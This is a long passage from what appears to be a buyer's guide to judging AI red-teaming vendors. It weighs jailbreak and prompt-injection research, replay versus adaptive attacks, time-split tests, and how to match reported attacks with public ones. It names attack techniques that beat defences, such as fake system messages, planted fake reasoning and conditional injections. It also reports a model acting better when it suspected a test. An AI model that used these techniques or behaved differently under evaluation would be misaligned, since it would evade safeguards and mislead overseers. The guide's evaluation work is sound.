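Stronger evidence that attacks differ comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict which attempts would succeed. When the test included only methods from the training data, the probes were at least 70% accurate on all five models and more than 80% accurate on three. The researchers then left each of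 the ten most successful methods out of the training in turn. On the omitted method, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, where the probes transferred well.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods rely on different features of the prompt. If all methods worked the same way inside the model, a probe trained on nine of them should do reasonably well on a tenth. They also used the probes to alter the models' activations, which made the models more or less likely to comply, so the probes had detected something that affects compliance.

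Poor transfer could also come from flaws in the probes. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes that detect harmful requests. The probes' accuracy was above 98% on familiar data but fell by as much as 99 percentage points on unfamiliar datasets. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of the requests as malicious because they had largely learned phrasing and trigger words. Kirch and colleagues' probes predict whether a jailbreak will succeed instead, so the criticism doesn't apply to them directly. But it means that a probe can fail on a new attack even if the attack exploits an old weakness.

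### Where the two sides really disagree

Much of the dispute comes from counting at different levels. Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks fell into 131 groups of similar prompts, but when Jiang and colleagues applied their method to 666 prompts from that project, they found 510 distinct tactics. Both counts are valid, because Shen and colleagues grouped whole prompts while Jiang and colleagues grouped the tricks inside them. Wei and colleagues use the two failures to explain why such tricks work, and Yu and colleagues use the refusal feature to describe what happens in the model when they do.

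Researchers can interpret similar measurements in opposite ways. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions in a model's activations align, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for unrelated ones. Ball and colleagues found similarities of mainly 0.4 to 0.6 between the changes that different jailbreaks cause, and took this as a sign of a shared mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of refusal, from refusing hate speech to declining a question that is too vague to answer. It also found similarities of typically 0.4 to 0.6, but described the directions as distinct. The two teams measured different things on different models, so their numbers may not be comparable, but a similarity of 0.5 is consistent with the directions being partly shared and partly separate.

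Joad and colleagues found that pushing a model along any of their refusal directions made it refuse more often, and that refusals of harmless requests rose by about the same amount whichever direction they used. When they broke the directions down into smaller features, some features were common to many kinds of refusal and others were specific to one. They concluded that the simple and the complex pictures "describe different levels of the same phenomenon".

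This weakens the case that jailbreaks blocked by the same fix work the same way. Every successful jailbreak ends with the model failing to refuse, so a strong enough push towards refusal may block all of them, even if they work differently. Other research also suggests that a single refusal feature is too simple an explanation. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal can depend on as many as five independent directions in all the models it tested. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work that distinguishes recognising harm from refusing. Under some jailbreaks, a model's activations still mark the request as harmful, but the model doesn't refuse. One attack could therefore keep the model from recognising the harm, while another keeps it from refusing even though it has recognised the harm.

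There is still a practical disagreement about how many attacks one fix can stop. Yu and colleagues trained three models to refuse harmful requests even with the refusal feature removed, and report that this lowered the success rates of a range of attacks, which favours a small number of classes. Tehabsim and colleagues' results favour a larger number, because no detector they tested worked well on all twelve types of attack. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless prompts, none of the detectors that read internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average. Both results can be true, because retraining a model and adding a detector are different kinds of fix.

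Grade 5 therefore defines a class of attack by its fix, which gives the buyer something to check. If a class meant a broad failure of safety training, almost nothing would be new, and if it meant a tactic, a vendor could report a new class every week. The grade is provisional, because a better general fix could later merge two classes into one.

### Diversity is not novelty

Diversity is how much the attacks in a set differ from one another, while novelty is how much they differ from what was already public. A vendor could write a very diverse report by taking one prompt from each of 50 public techniques. Another could discover an unpublished technique and use it in 400 nearly identical prompts, producing a report that is novel but repetitive.

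Researchers often advertise the diversity of the attacks their automated red-teaming methods find. Quality-diversity search looks for strong attacks of many different kinds. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) describes a version in which the program keeps a grid with risk categories, such as privacy or hate, along one side and attack styles along the other. It repeatedly picks a prompt, has a language model rewrite it for a chosen square, and keeps the new version if a judge finds the target's answer more harmful than before. The researchers fix both lists before the search begins, so the program can fill the grid with better prompts but doesn't add new attack styles.

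Toh and colleagues report a score of 0.95 on Shannon's evenness index, compared with 0.89 for the earlier method they built on. In its standard form, the index is

evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ÷ ln n

where pᵢ is the share of successes in category i and n is the number of categories. The categories here are the eleven kinds of risk, not techniques. A vendor that used the same DAN prompt in all eleven and succeeded equally often in each would get a perfect score of 1.

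*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "unique" in a similarly limited way. It counts a successful prompt as unique if it shares few enough pairs of adjacent words with the successful prompts already found. It measures diversity by grouping up to 1,000 successful prompts by meaning and counting the topics. Neither step compares the prompts with public collections, so "1,000 unique attacks" could all use one old technique.

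Diversity is still worth measuring because a more diverse test would show its buyer more ways to attack the model, and an ordinary success rate can be high even when the successful attacks are alike. Jiang and colleagues gave each method 30 attempts per request and averaged its success rates at finding one, two, three, four and five different attacks that worked. Against Vicuna, an older open model, their method scored 88% and PAIR scored 60%, although PAIR was slightly ahead when one working attack was enough.

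Those attacks combined tactics that users had already tried in the logged conversations. *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, from Help Net Security, describes a newer Capital One method that uses the same crowdsourced tactics. Such a method may well find unpublished combinations, but its diversity score won't identify them.

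## What known attacks can and cannot predict about future attackers

A replay suite measures how a system responds to a fixed list of existing attacks. Buyers usually commission red teaming to learn how the system will cope with future attackers, who can search beyond that list for an attack that works.

### An average and a maximum

Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against the system, under a stated judge and number of tries. A replay suite contains a fixed list L of n attacks, and its attack success rate estimates the average over that list:

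R = (1/n) × Σ s(a), summed over every attack a in L

A future attacker doesn't pick from the list at random. They try something, read the answer and try something better, so the buyer's risk depends on the best attack they can reach:

M(B) = the highest s(a) among all attacks that someone with budget B can find

The budget B covers time, skill, money and access to the system. If the attacker can find every attack on the list, M(B) is at least as high as the result of the best listed attack, and so at least as high as R. A high R therefore proves that the system is weak, but M(B) can still be high when R is low.

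Suppose 999 of 1,000 public prompts always fail against the bookshop chatbot and one always works. R is 0.1%, yet anyone who tries all 1,000 prompts will succeed. The buyer can find the working prompt by reading the individual results instead of the average, but those results won't reveal attacks that weren't on the list.

Adaptive testing doesn't measure M(B) exactly either. If a red team finds an attack with an 81% success rate, M(B) is at least 81% for a team with its budget, but failing to find an attack doesn't show that M(B) is low. Nasr and colleagues accept this limit on their own tests, saying that experiments can show that a determined attempt to break a defence failed but can't prove the defence robust.

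### How a list loses its value

A list of attacks is most informative when the developer has never seen it. It is then a sample, though a biased one, of what attackers come up with, and the system's results on it give some evidence of how the system would handle similar attacks that aren't on the list.

Once the developer trains the model on the attacks in L, or builds a filter from them, s(a) falls for those attacks and R falls too. M(B) may not change, because an attacker can switch to a variant that the training or filter doesn't cover. A buyer who sees R drop from 40% to 1% can't tell from that number whether the developer removed a weakness or taught the system to recognise 1,000 examples.

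Nasr and colleagues tested several defences that had been developed or evaluated against known attacks, and broke them with attacks adapted to each one. RPO adds protective text to the prompt. Its developers optimised that text against earlier attacks, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 98% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's stock attacks, but 96% when the researchers searched for attacks that worked against it. They observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

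Training on attacks can still help. In earlier work on image classifiers, training against a fixed set of attacks failed quickly, but developers got meaningful robustness when they generated new attacks against the current model throughout training. Even then, the protection covered only the kind of attack used in training. An old list of attacks is also still useful as a regression test, since a buyer needs to know if an attack that had stopped working starts to work again.

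### When a model recognises the test

A replay can also mislead if the model recognises a public prompt as a test and behaves better than it would with a real user. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives figures on this for Muse Spark, a model released in April 2026 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Meta used a classifier to look for signs in that reasoning that the model suspected a test.

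According to the report's summary, the model voiced suspicion in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. The detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, which fit the report's results for individual benchmarks better. Either way, the model voiced suspicion at least nine times as often on public benchmarks.

Meta suggests this may be because the model read about the public benchmarks during training or because the internal scenarios looked more realistic.

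The model sometimes behaved better when it voiced suspicion. When Meta asked about images that were missing, the model made up an answer in 14% of the cases where it had voiced suspicion and 32% of the others. Two other benchmarks showed statistically significant improvements, while most showed no clear difference. Meta cautions that some other factor could explain both the suspicion and the behaviour. An obviously artificial question, for example, might cause both.

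These benchmarks test traits such as honesty and obedience to the right instructions. They aren't collections of jailbreaks, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a replay suite. In one deception test, the model's reasoning identified "a classic 'red-teaming evaluation, simulation mode' jailbreak" and concluded that it must not comply. A developer wants that response to an attack, but the buyer worries that the model may refuse because the prompt is familiar, and would answer if an attacker made the same request in an unfamiliar way.

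### What changes when attackers adapt

The CAISI experiment of January 2025 held back some tasks, so the rise in attack success rate from 11% to 81% can't have come from practising on the test itself. The rise also doesn't come from averaging many weak stock attacks, because both percentages are for the strongest attack in each set.

The red team built the new attacks for AgentDojo's simulated Workspace alone, but they also succeeded in its Travel, Slack and Banking settings. The target, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor did. A buyer who replayed only those older attacks on both versions would have seen that the model had improved but greatly underestimated its remaining weakness.

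Nasr and colleagues (October 2025) asked whether the same thing happens with defences that developers add to a model. They took 12 published defences and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. One method used a model's gradients, as GCG does. Another trained a language model by reinforcement learning to propose better attacks. A third used a language model to repeatedly mutate the most successful prompts. They compared some of the results with those of human attackers in a competition they ran.

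| Kind of defence | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

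The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge is unlikely to explain the results. They used different tasks for different defences, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. For example, PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is safer than Circuit Breakers, because PIGuard blocks prompt injections and Circuit Breakers blocks jailbreaks.

Automated attackers also missed attacks that people found. On a subset of scenarios, the search method succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Because the human result pools the attempts of hundreds of people, it is better evidence of what a crowd can find than of any one attacker's chances.

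### Attacks that carry over to other models

Most buyers can't organise a competition, but they can reuse attacks from one. Results from Gray Swan AI's competition for people attacking AI agents suggest that how well this works depends on where the attacks came from. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. An injection usually counted as a success only if it made the agent take a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

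The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These averages include beginners' attempts and drafts that participants never submitted for judging. Despite its low average, Claude Opus 4.5 was broken by at least one participant in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%).

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, also points out in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on more robust models tended to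 work on less robust ones, but not the other way round.

The pattern is strong, but the exact percentages are less reliable because the sample is only 44 attacks. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adjust it for others, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally worked on.

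Two replay suites of the same size can therefore differ greatly in value to a buyer. Passing a suite is mildly reassuring if its attacks once beat a very robust model, but hardly informative if they beat only weak ones. A vendor should be able to say which system each prompt originally beat.

Replaying the competition's public attacks could be badly misleading. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks on Qwen, choosing ones that hadn't worked on any closed model, meaning a model whose developer keeps its weights private. They gave the full dataset to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. A vendor who ran the 95 public attacks against one of those closed models would probably report an attack success rate close to zero, because the researchers had selected attacks that failed on it.

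### How much of this was new

All three studies give good evidence that attackers do better when they adapt, but much weaker evidence that attackers need new techniques. CAISI doesn't describe its techniques, so outsiders can't grade them.

Nasr and colleagues describe some of their attacks, and most look familiar. A request framed as research for a spy thriller got past RPO, and a fake system message got past StruQ. For defences that add text to the prompt, the researchers noticed no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the defence. Most of these attacks would be grade 3 on the five-grade scale, which covers known techniques adapted to the target.

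The attack on MELON came closest to being original. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. The automated search found injections with conditional instructions that did not trigger the malicious action during this second run. But conditional instructions are hardly new, and the search found these after the researchers gave it full details of the defence.

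In the agent competition, Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the techniques in the submissions and reduced the labels to 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, planting fake reasoning for the agent to continue, worked 4.3% of the time. The next two were telling the agent to stop thinking critically and combining offers of reward with threats of punishment. The researchers call these two classic social engineering that earlier work had widely discussed.

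One participant found an unusually effective technique, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel. The participant's 63 nearly identical attacks together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers compared submissions only with one another, not with older public prompts, so it isn't clear whether the technique was new or an effective version of an old role-play.

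On this evidence, a collection of known techniques is a fairly good guide to the ideas future attackers will use, but a poor guide to how often they will succeed, because success depends on how well they adapt those ideas to the target.

### The attackers a buyer is likely to meet

Worst-case tests may exaggerate the danger. After testing 100 generative AI products, Microsoft's red team recommended prioritizing simple techniques because real attackers are more likely to use them. Many attackers don't need anything better. Someone who wants a chatbot to say something embarrassing can paste in a public prompt and, if it fails, try another company's chatbot.

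The tests described above gave attackers help that such a person wouldn't have. Nasr and colleagues assume attackers have plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether an attacker can break a defence, not how much effort it takes. When they attacked filters, they gave the attacking program the filter's confidence score. Participants in the agent competition saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

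If nearly all attackers replay public prompts, R may look like the more realistic number. But a small group of better attackers can still dominate the results. Let q be the share of attack attempts that come from people who only replay. Then

overall success rate = q × R + (1 − q) × M

where M is the success rate of the people who search. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 95% of attempts are replays that succeed 1% of the time, and that the other 5% succeed 80% of the time. The overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 5%, and the 5% of attempts by skilled attackers account for four fifths of all successes. A skilled attacker may also post the prompt online, where anyone can pick it up and replay it.

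The objection therefore depends on the resources needed to search. If the search takes a research laboratory, most buyers can ignore M. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (June 2026) tested AutoDojo, an attacker that needs far fewer resources.

AutoDojo starts from existing prompt injections and tries them on the agent. A commercial language model analyses the five best so far, proposes possible reasons why they did well or badly, and writes one new version. The program repeats this six times and keeps the most successful version. The attacker has access only to how often each version worked, not to which defence the agent has, if any, or what the user will ask for.

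The researchers tried this on five models, each with no defence and with nine different defences. The table compares AutoDojo with the stock attack from AgentDojo on two of the models.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini, stock | GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo | Claude Haiku 4.5, stock | Claude Haiku 4.5, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
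| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The GPT-4o-mini results show that replaying known attacks can overstate how well a defense works. PIGuard, a filter that deletes suspicious sentences, stopped every stock attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones. The rate reached 64% when the user let the material the agent was reading determine its actions, for example by telling it to do everything on an online to-do list. In such cases, an injection can pass for ordinary data, leaving the filter no obvious instruction to delete. PIGuard also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 67% to 44%.

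The study replayed attacks from two published adaptive methods that had produced some of AutoDojo's starting material. Without further changes, these attacks succeeded against PIGuard 4% and 11% of the time, far less often than AutoDojo's attacks. Most of the gain came from adapting the attacks to this particular agent.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is an example of the opposite. AutoDojo's success rate against it never exceeded 1.8%, with or without a defence, so a buyer who had replayed the stock attacks would have drawn roughly the right conclusion about an attacker with few resources. The study suggests that newer models resist the stock attacks because their training data probably included those public strings. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit all the results. Haiku also resisted the adapted versions, and the stock attack still succeeded 48% of the time against Gemini 2.5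 Flash, which came out the year after AgentDojo, so publishing an attack evidently doesn't make every later model immune to it.

Adapting the attack did not always help, either. The stock attack did better than AutoDojo in 17 of the 50 combinations of model and defence, mostly where the defence was weak or absent. A real attacker could try both and use whichever worked, so a tester should do the same.

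AutoDojo therefore answers the complaint about unrealistic resources only for some systems. Six rounds with a rented model exposed weaknesses in a filter that had looked perfect but did little against the most resistant model, though a more determined attacker might do better. AutoDojo's attacker also needs to find out whether each attempt worked, which is easy with a public product but much harder with a company's internal assistant.

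### How Meta combines known and adaptive attacks

AI developers publish safety reports, often called system cards, when they release a model. The Muse Spark report shows how a developer can use both public and adaptive attacks in the same test, and how much each adds.

Meta began with 202 harmful requests, most from the public benchmark StrongREJECT. It put each request through up to five stages, stopping as soon as one succeeded.

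| Stage | Attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | The plain request |
| 2 | 23 public templates, sent unchanged |
| 3 | 15 combinations or variations of common techniques, and 15 prompts that a model writes for the request |
| 4 | 16 longer and more elaborate prompts for each request |
| 5 | A language model that holds a conversation of up to five turns and learns from failed attempts |

The method reports the share of requests that got through by the end of each stage. A buyer can read the stage 2 figure as the result of a replay and the stage 5 figure as an estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve. The rise from one stage to the next shows what the stronger attacks add. It doesn't show how strong a later stage would be on its own, since that stage receives only the requests on which all earlier attacks failed.

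By the end of stage 5, 44.6% of the requests had got through to Muse Spark, 31.7% to Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% to GPT-5.4 and 81.7% to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark had held up better than Claude Opus 4.6 against the long, elaborate prompts of stage 4, but it fell behind in stage 5, when the attacker began to adapt over several turns. A buyer who compared the two models only on single-message results could have picked the one that did worse against a persistent attacker.

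Meta compared its own model with competitors' models, and the attacker in stage 5 relied on a version of Muse Spark without safety training. Some of the competitors' models also had filters that Meta couldn't switch off. These are reasons to be careful with the ranking, although Meta had little to gain from a test in which its model came third.

Meta AI, the public assistant built on Muse Spark, did worse than the model itself, initially letting through 63% of the requests. Meta traced most of the difference to the assistant's system prompt, which made the model more willing to help. Rewriting the prompt lowered the figure to 52%. A vendor's test of the underlying model can therefore miss a weakness that the buyer's system prompt creates.

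To test prompt injection, Meta replaced AgentDojo's stock attacks with an attacker model that gets up to six turns, after finding that this attacker always outperformed them. It succeeded against Muse Spark 11.7% of the time on one attempt and 33.2% within five, compared with 0.2% and 0.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark's name identifies the tasks but not the attack, so two companies can both report an AgentDojo score when one has replayed the public attack strings and the other has used an adaptive attacker.

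A human red team from the company HandshakeAI also spent about 149 hours on the work and made 58 attempts to jailbreak Meta AI, nine of which succeeded. After Meta made changes, the testers returned to 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions. They rewrote the prompts and changed tactics instead of replaying the originals, and two of the 34 still worked.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers a later version of the model, so a buyer should treat these figures as an example of method, not as a description of the current product.

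### The time-split test

A buyer can estimate how a system copes with unfamiliar attacks by testing it with attacks its developer couldn't have prepared for. In a time-split test, the tester freezes the system on a chosen date and attacks it only with techniques that became public afterwards. Anti-virus testers use a similar procedure, called a retrospective test, in which they stop a product's updates on a certain day and expose it to malware that appeared later.

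To run one, the tester keeps a copy of the whole system as it stood on date T, including the model version, system prompt, filters and tools. Some months later, the tester collects techniques first published after T and runs them alongside a set from before T, with the same harmful requests, judge and number of tries. The difference between the two success rates is

gap = R(after T) − R(before T)

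In a hypothetical test, the owner of the bookshop chatbot freezes a copy on 1 March. By September, 2 of 100 older attacks (2%) and 6 of 20 newer ones (30%) succeed against the copy. The chatbot apparently resisted the older attacks in large part because they were familiar.

Another possible explanation is that the newer attacks are simply better. As a control, the tester can run both sets on an open model released before either set was public. If the newer attacks also do much better on that model, at least some of the gap comes from their strength and not from the chatbot's training.

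CAISI's experiment held back tasks rather than dates, so it didn't measure how well earlier attacks predict later ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks from the competition on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been part of it. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower rate isn't clear evidence of progress, because the set included attacks that participants had developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which put the older model at a disadvantage.

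Dates are the weakest part of a time-split test. A technique can circulate privately for months before it is public, as one group of Discord prompts did. Developers may also see attacks before publication. Gray Swan AI's competition, for example, passed data on successful attacks to the companies whose models were involved. A technique published after the cutoff date T could therefore already have been in the developer's training data, making the system look better prepared for new attacks than it is.

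A recently published attack may still use an old technique. If most of the later set is reworded role-play, the test measures how well the system handles new wording. The tester should therefore grade the attacks for novelty first and report the results for each grade separately.

That leaves few attacks to test with. Anti-virus laboratories can collect new malware in bulk, but a tester may find only a handful of really unfamiliar jailbreak techniques in six months. If ten such techniques all fail, the success rate for techniques of that kind could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of ten failures in a row:

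(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05

Even this assumes that the ten are independent and typical of what attackers will try next.

Freezing the system can also be difficult. A buyer who rents a model from a developer may be able to choose a fixed version, but the developer can still change the filters around it or withdraw the version. Meta notes that its product changes so often that its results only describe the system around the time of launch. If the buyer can't keep a full copy, the vendor should at least record what changed between T and the day of the test, since a filter added in that time could have been built from the attacks in the later set.

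A time-split test is still a replay. Its attacks are newer, but nobody has adapted them to the buyer's system, and the studies of adaptive attackers suggest that adaptation can matter more than age. A buyer with a larger budget can have the tester use the later techniques as starting points and adapt each one to the frozen copy. The plain replay shows how well the unfamiliar techniques work unchanged, and the difference between the two sets of results shows how much adapting them adds.

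## Tracing a vendor's findings to public sources

To learn how much of a report was already public, a buyer has to compare the vendor's attacks with published ones. It works best to collect the raw records first, then check what free tools find on the same system, remove the harmful request from each attack, merge duplicates, group the remaining attacks by technique, and search dated public sources for each group.

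### The evidence to ask for

A summary of findings isn't enough for this, so the buyer should ask for the records behind it.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts, as text files | Comparing the exact wording of every turn. Screenshots lose invisible characters that an attack may depend on. |
| Date and time of each attempt | Checking whether a public source is older than the attack |
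| Names, versions and settings of the tools | Finding out which public prompts the tools contained that day |
| Version of the target, with its system prompt and filters | Repeating the test on the same system |
| Instructions and starting prompts for any attacker model | Separating the techniques the vendor supplied from anything the model came up with |
| Failed attempts | Calculating the success rate and seeing how the vendor reached a working prompt |

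Vendors have the least reason to volunteer their failed attempts. In the agent competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so a vendor that counted only its submissions could report a success rate four times as high with the same attacks.

Failed attempts also show how the vendor worked. If a refusal mentions spoilers and the next prompt avoids the word, the vendor was probably adapting its prompts to the model's replies. If the vendor sent 60 templates a second apart, in the same order as a file on GitHub, it was replaying that file.

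If a vendor objects that its prompts are trade secrets, an independent reviewer could match them to public sources under a confidentiality agreement. A list of the prompts' digital fingerprints is a poor substitute because it reveals only exact copies.

### A baseline from free tools

The buyer, or someone it trusts, next runs free tools such as garak and Promptfoo against the same version of the system, using the vendor's harmful requests, judge and number of tries. If a technique succeeds in this baseline run, the buyer could have found it without the vendor.

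The baseline should begin with the plain requests and no technique at all, since repeated tries alone may explain some of the vendor's successes.

The tools' own categories are a poor guide to which tests to run. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* describes the HarmBench plugin as a test of prompt injection, although HarmBench is a list of harmful requests. The same page lists a plugin that sends whatever prompts the user supplies, so a buyer can add public templates that the tool doesn't include.

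A single run can easily miss a technique that works only some of the time. If a technique works on 10% of tries, five independent tries will all fail 59% of the time, and thirty will all fail 4% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues' reruns showed that unreliable attacks are common.

If the developer changes a filter between the vendor's test and the baseline, a public technique may fail in the baseline and look like something only the vendor could find. It is safest to run both on the same frozen copy of the system, or at least in the same week.

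After sorting the vendor's findings by technique, the buyer subtracts the baseline from them one technique at a time. Subtracting totals would be meaningless, because if the vendor has 400 successes and the free tools have 300, the vendor may have found 100 more of the same attacks or 400 completely different ones. The subtracted findings are still weaknesses in the system that the buyer needs to deal with.

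### Taking out the harmful request

Two prompts that ask about the same crime share a lot of vocabulary, even if one uses role-play and the other a fake system message, so a program that compares whole prompts will tend to group them together. For example, *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) grouped plain harmful prompts by meaning, and the groups supported the paper's own categories of cyberattack. This method is useful for sorting prompts by topic, but a buyer who wants to judge whether an attack is new needs to sort them by technique.

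*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) treats a jailbreak prompt as a combination of a goal, which is the harmful request, and a framing, which is how the attacker presents it. Jiang and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-4 reduce each jailbreak to the simple request inside it, then list the tactics around it. A buyer can do the same to a vendor's prompts and replace each request with the word REQUEST.

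The buyer should also remove other incidental details. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people install in AI agents. Before looking for shared templates, they replaced names, web addresses, file paths and similar details with placeholders, but kept the words that describe behaviour, such as reading a file or sending data. For a prompt injection, the buyer would remove the attacker's email address but keep the sentence that presents the text as coming from an administrator.

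In some attacks, the request is hard to separate from the technique. If a user asks for a story whose plot is the forbidden information, the same sentences contain both. The buyer can write a one-line description of how such an attack works and compare it with similar descriptions of published attacks.

Text that is encoded or in another language needs decoding or translating first. The buyer should keep the original and note which encoding or language it used, since the encoding may be the whole technique.

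### Exact copies and overlapping words

The quickest comparison uses a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a text. Identical texts have the same hash, but changing even one letter changes it. Dziemian and colleagues used hashes to remove repeated attacks on the same model and scenario.

Exact matching catches only verbatim copies. Wang and colleagues began with 8,414 malicious records from 11 sources. Removing exact copies left 7,562, and ignoring formatting differences such as blank lines removed only 23 more. Grouping the remaining 7,539 by shared template produced 4,588 groups. A buyer who stopped at exact matching would have counted many variations on shared templates as separate attacks.

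A common way to find such variations is to break each text into overlapping sequences of words and measure how many sequences the two texts share. The Jaccard similarity of texts A and B is

J(A, B) = number of sequences in both ÷ number of sequences in either

Take two made-up openings for the bookshop chatbot: "you are a retired librarian who answers every question" and "you are a retired teacher who answers every question". Each has nine words and therefore seven three-word sequences. They share four: "you are a", "are a retired", "who answers every" and "answers every question". The number in either is 7 + 7 − 4 = 10, so

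J = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4

Changing one word in nine removed more than half of the similarity. If the opening becomes "you are an old sea captain who answers every question", only two sequences out of 13 match the librarian's, and J falls to 0.15, even though the technique is the same.

Length also distorts the measure. Suppose a vendor puts the whole librarian sentence inside a prompt with 200 different three-word sequences. J is 7 ÷ 200, or 0.035, although the vendor has copied every word. Another measure, containment, avoids this by dividing by the number of sequences in the shorter text. All seven of the sentence's sequences appear in the prompt, so containment is 100%. Wang and colleagues combined both measures with three others in one weighted score.

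Word overlap can also link attacks that have little in common. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two different algebra questions that matched because they had the same four answer options. Unrelated jailbreaks could match in the same way, because jailbreaks have stock phrases and a vendor may put the same polite opening on every prompt.

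### Similar meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity. The comparison doesn't depend on shared words, so it can match the text about the librarian with the one about the sea captain.

Yang and colleagues tested how well these methods recognise a disguised text. They wanted to know whether exam questions used to test AI models had leaked into training data in altered form, a matching problem similar to spotting recycled jailbreaks. For each of three school and university subjects, they took 100 pairs of a question and its rephrased version, and 100 random pairs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true pairs a method finds with the share of its matches that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

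| Method | Rephrased in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sequences of ten words | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.11 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 1 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 as judge | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

The zeros for word sequences overstate the method's weakness, because Yang and colleagues' rephrasing program checks its output with a detector such as word overlap and rephrases again if the detector still finds a match. The test therefore favours texts that this method can't catch. But a vendor could do the same to old jailbreaks with very little effort.

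Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for disguised duplicates that had arisen without such a program. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for programming problems equivalent to ones in two public tests. No single standard text-matching method caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates they confirmed, and the methods together caught 11% on one test and 0.6% on the other. Olmo's developers had already filtered their data for copies, which may have left mostly the hard cases. Even so, a failed text search is very weak evidence that an attack is original.

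Embeddings may also capture little of the meaning of a prompt in Base64 or a homemade code, because the model that produces them may not decode it. Every method that compares single messages struggles with attacks that unfold over several turns. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* notes that an attacker can spread an instruction across a conversation so that no one message gives it away. For example, someone might ask the bookshop chatbot about a novel's characters, then about each character's last scene, and each question would look innocent. The buyer has to compare the sequence of moves, which usually means describing it in words first.

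### Setting a threshold

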